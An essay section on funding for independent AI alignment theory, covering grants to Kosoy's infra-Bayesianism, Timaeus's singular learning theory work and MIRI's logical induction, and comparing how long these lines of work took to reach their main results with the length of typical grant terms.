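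Kosoy and Appel began publishing the theory in August 2020, three months before the Long-Term Future Fund made its first grant to Kosoy. The fund gave her $100,000, more than a quarter of the $355,000 it allotted to ten projects in that round (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Habryka had not fully understood the agenda and relied on references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought it worth pursuing and wanted her to have the money, though not all thought it the single most promising direction. Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in the round.

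A year after that grant, Kosoy had extended the theory to agents that must work out where they are located in the physical world. Habryka would have struggled to judge this, as he still relied on other people's opinions when he approved the second $100,000, the half of the stipend that MIRI matched. Bergal and colleagues record his guess that the work would mostly expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, though he warned that he did not put much trust in his own predictions about it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, another funder, paid £9,600 for a three-month project just to summarise infra-Bayesianism.

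Kosoy's later papers, from 2024 and 2025, contain regret bounds for agents of this kind, which specialists in learning theory can check. In 2025 the SFF recommended $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the group she leads. Her programme has run for more than eight years on a mixture of LTFF money, MIRI money and a grant to an organisation. At least one of the stipends lasted two years, so the programme is poor evidence that one-year grants can support long research.

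### Timaeus

Timaeus began as a six-month project. Its founders wanted to use singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, to understand how structure forms inside neural networks during training.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its error is a² + b². Tightening the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the area of acceptable settings a hundredfold. If the error is instead (ab)², so that only the product of the parameters matters, any setting where either parameter is 0 is perfect. With both parameters between −1 and 1, the same tightening then shrinks the acceptable area only about sixfold. Solutions with this kind of slack are easier for a learning process to find, and Watanabe's "learning coefficient" measures how much slack there is. Neural networks have a great deal of it, because many different parameter settings produce the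 same behaviour.

Timaeus's founders expected training to pass through phase transitions, sudden changes in which a network acquires new structure. Someone who could detect these changes might be able to catch a dangerous ability as it formed. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it published the strongest criticism its founders knew of, which was that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions were in neural networks or whether they were a useful target for alignment. Answering those questions was one of the founders' top priorities.

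Unlike most questions in agent foundations, that one could begin to be answered quickly by experiments. By February 2024, six months after the first grant, researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators had reported that small language models learn in distinct stages. They located these stages partly by tracking an estimate of the learning coefficient. A funder could see that the project was making progress without following the algebraic geometry.

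According to Manifund (2026), its regrantors gave Timaeus about $143,000 in August 2023, with Hubinger among the leading donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $455,000 that autumn. Timaeus had hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well. The SFF reports that it recommended $343,000 in 2024, and Manifund's donors gave more. Timaeus first received grants of the size it had hoped for in 2025, when Coefficient Giving gave it $2 million and $1.5 million. The SFF has supported Timaeus every year from 2023 to 2026, though part of the later money depended on donations from others.

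Timaeus only briefly resembled a lone theorist living on stipends. It hired research assistants within months, and Murfet, one of its central researchers, still had his tenured post. Its case fits Gleave's view of independent work as a short stage on the way to an organisation. The founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that the first grant had let the team start months sooner.

Manifund, whose regrantors made that first grant, has calculated a return on it as if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The multiple falls to 36 without the $52 million that Resolution has yet to earn. Both figures measure how much a later funder was willing to pay, which may be a reasonable guide to the team's reputation but doesn't show what its theory has done for alignment. The calculation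 is also based on what may be the most successful grant of its year.

### A comparison from salaried theorists

MIRI, an organisation that paid salaries, produced logical induction, its best-known mathematical result. Logical induction concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot represent uncertainty about whether a distant digit of π is a 7. An agent constantly faces this kind of uncertainty when it thinks about its own future reasoning or another program's.

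MIRI's research agenda of December 2014 listed logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to settle, among its open problems. In October 2015 Garrabrant, Demski and others published a partial answer for one kind of statement, that a number far too large to compute begins with a 1. In a series of such numbers, about 30% will begin with a 1 if the first digits follow the usual pattern. The paper gave an algorithm whose probabilities settle on that value, which is called passing the Benford test.

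Garrabrant and four colleagues gave the general answer in September 2016, 21 months after the agenda. They imagined a market in which traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements at prices set by the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved from this condition alone that the reasoner's probabilities become consistent in the limit, and that it learns patterns long before it can prove them. For example, it gives each possible value of that digit of π a probability of about 10%. They also found an algorithm that meets the condition but is far too slow to use.

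The comparison with independent theorists is imperfect because some of the people who wrote the 2015 paper were doctoral students, not MIRI staff. Still, the final result came from a group whose pay did not depend on a yearly application.

### What a funder could have seen after a year

The table leaves out Timaeus, whose research is partly experimental and has no single main theorem.

| Line of work | Counted from | Published within about a year | Main result | Time to main result |
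|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | Grant of April 2021 | Telephone Theorem, after 5 months | December 2023 | 32 months |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Agenda of July 2018 | Paper on learning with an adviser, after about 12 months | August 2020 | 25 months |
| Logical induction | Agenda of December 2014 | Benford test, after 10 months | September 2016 | 21 months |

All three took about two to three years, though the starting dates are somewhat arbitrary because Wentworth and Kosoy had both already been thinking about their subjects for some time. A one-year grant starting on any of these dates would have ended before the main result, and a three-year grant would have covered it.

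Each theorist or group produced a result within a year, but not always soon enough for a renewal. A theorist on a one-year grant from Lightcone Commons has under eight months of research to describe in a renewal application. Wentworth's theorem would have been ready in time, but the Benford test would have been about two months late. Kosoy's paper would also have been late, and a funder could not have foreseen infra-Bayesianism from it because the paper solved a different problem.

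Funders mostly didn't evaluate these results by reading them. An unusual case is the third LTFF grant to Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher on AI forecasting, in 2021. The fund manager had read one of her reports, which compared bird and primate brains, and skimmed the draft of another, and could say where the data were too thin. The manager also listed ways long independent research goes wrong. It can drift away from what the field needs, the researcher may get too little criticism, and good work may go unread because no organisation circulates it. The manager suggested publishing more unfinished work, which would also help a theorist whose main result is two years off.

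The fund relied on other theorists' advice about Wentworth and Kosoy, and several of those theorists worked at organisations. In 2024 the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Anyone who wants small funders to support theory outside organisations therefore has some reason to care about the theorists inside them, because the funders need theorists to advise them.

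Wentworth and Hubinger guessed that they would mostly agree on which applications to fund. If they were right, the choice of evaluator may matter less than one might think. Neither tested the guess, and Wentworth didn't usually evaluate applications. It is more plausible for a fund that accepts many applications than for one that accepts few. Suppose two evaluators' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. About 67% of their choices would match if each funded the better half of the applications, but only about 32% would match if each funded the top tenth.

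The fund was generous when Wentworth made the remark. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF accepted 54% of the applications it fully evaluated in the second half of 2021. When money is short, a theorist's renewal depends much more on who evaluates the application. The "sort of tenure" that Hubinger wanted for Wentworth has the same weakness, since it lasts only as long as the fund has money and someone there who shares Hubinger's view.

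### Sempere's count of early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the only systematic attempt to check how the LTFF's grantees did. It covers the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting them, and judged whether the grant had done what the fund hoped. The last column below is calculated from the others.

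| Outcome | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| All | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with unknown outcomes were successes, the share would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate lower, at 30% to 40%, and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be about right for the hits-based giving that Gleave described. One reader instead suspected that a fund taking enough risks would have had more failures.

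The six unknown cases accounted for 36% of the money. Sempere first assumed they had failed, then followed up on some and found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to understand. A theorist with two years of notes and no finished proof could easily fall into this group.

Sempere's review contains little about theory. The grants paid for projects as different as YouTube videos on AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere judged each by its own purpose. The April 2019 round included $30,000 for independent research on agent foundations, but the grant-by-grant version of the review is private, so readers can't tell how Sempere rated that grant. Sempere worried that public verdicts could hurt people who had taken a sensible risk and failed, and that some verdicts would be wrong.

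Sempere received $41,337 from the fund in November 2020 for a year of independent research, and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. This suggests that people first work unpaid, prove themselves, and get paid later. Wentworth and Kosoy both fit this observation. Wentworth had published his argument for natural abstractions before the 2021 grant, and Kosoy had published infra-Bayesianism before hers. Some of the work that seems to have come from short grants was therefore begun on savings or other money.

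### The projects nobody sees

These histories cover only people whose work survived. Suppose 20 theorists start on one-year grants, and each has an 80% chance at every renewal. Natural latents took 32 months, and a theorist would need two renewals to work that long. About 13 of the 20 would get both. The other seven would leave behind some forum posts and a line in a payout report, and nobody would know if one of them had been a year from a major theorem.

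Survivorship bias also weakens the finding that every successful line of work had something to show within a year. Funders may have stopped paying the theorists who had nothing. Logical induction is some evidence against this, since MIRI's staff didn't face annual renewals and a partial result still appeared within ten months. But it is also a remembered success, so the same bias applies. MIRI announced in 2020 that a largely secret research programme it had begun in 2017 had mostly failed. Salaries let its researchers continue the work for three years, and we know about the failure only because MIRI chose to announce it.

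The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list gives a rough idea of who stays funded. In 2026 the fund again recommended money for two of the five theorists and small groups it had recommended in 2025, with $500,000 for Eisenstat's programme and $207,000 for James Payor. Kosoy's laboratory, Wentworth and Lorell do not appear under those names in 2026, although the fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in that year's main round, up from $34.92 million the year before. They may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere, and the list may be incomplete.

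No one can say what longer grants would have produced. If Wentworth had received three years of funding in 2021, he might have reached the natural latents theorems sooner, or he might have spent the time building the tools he had originally proposed.
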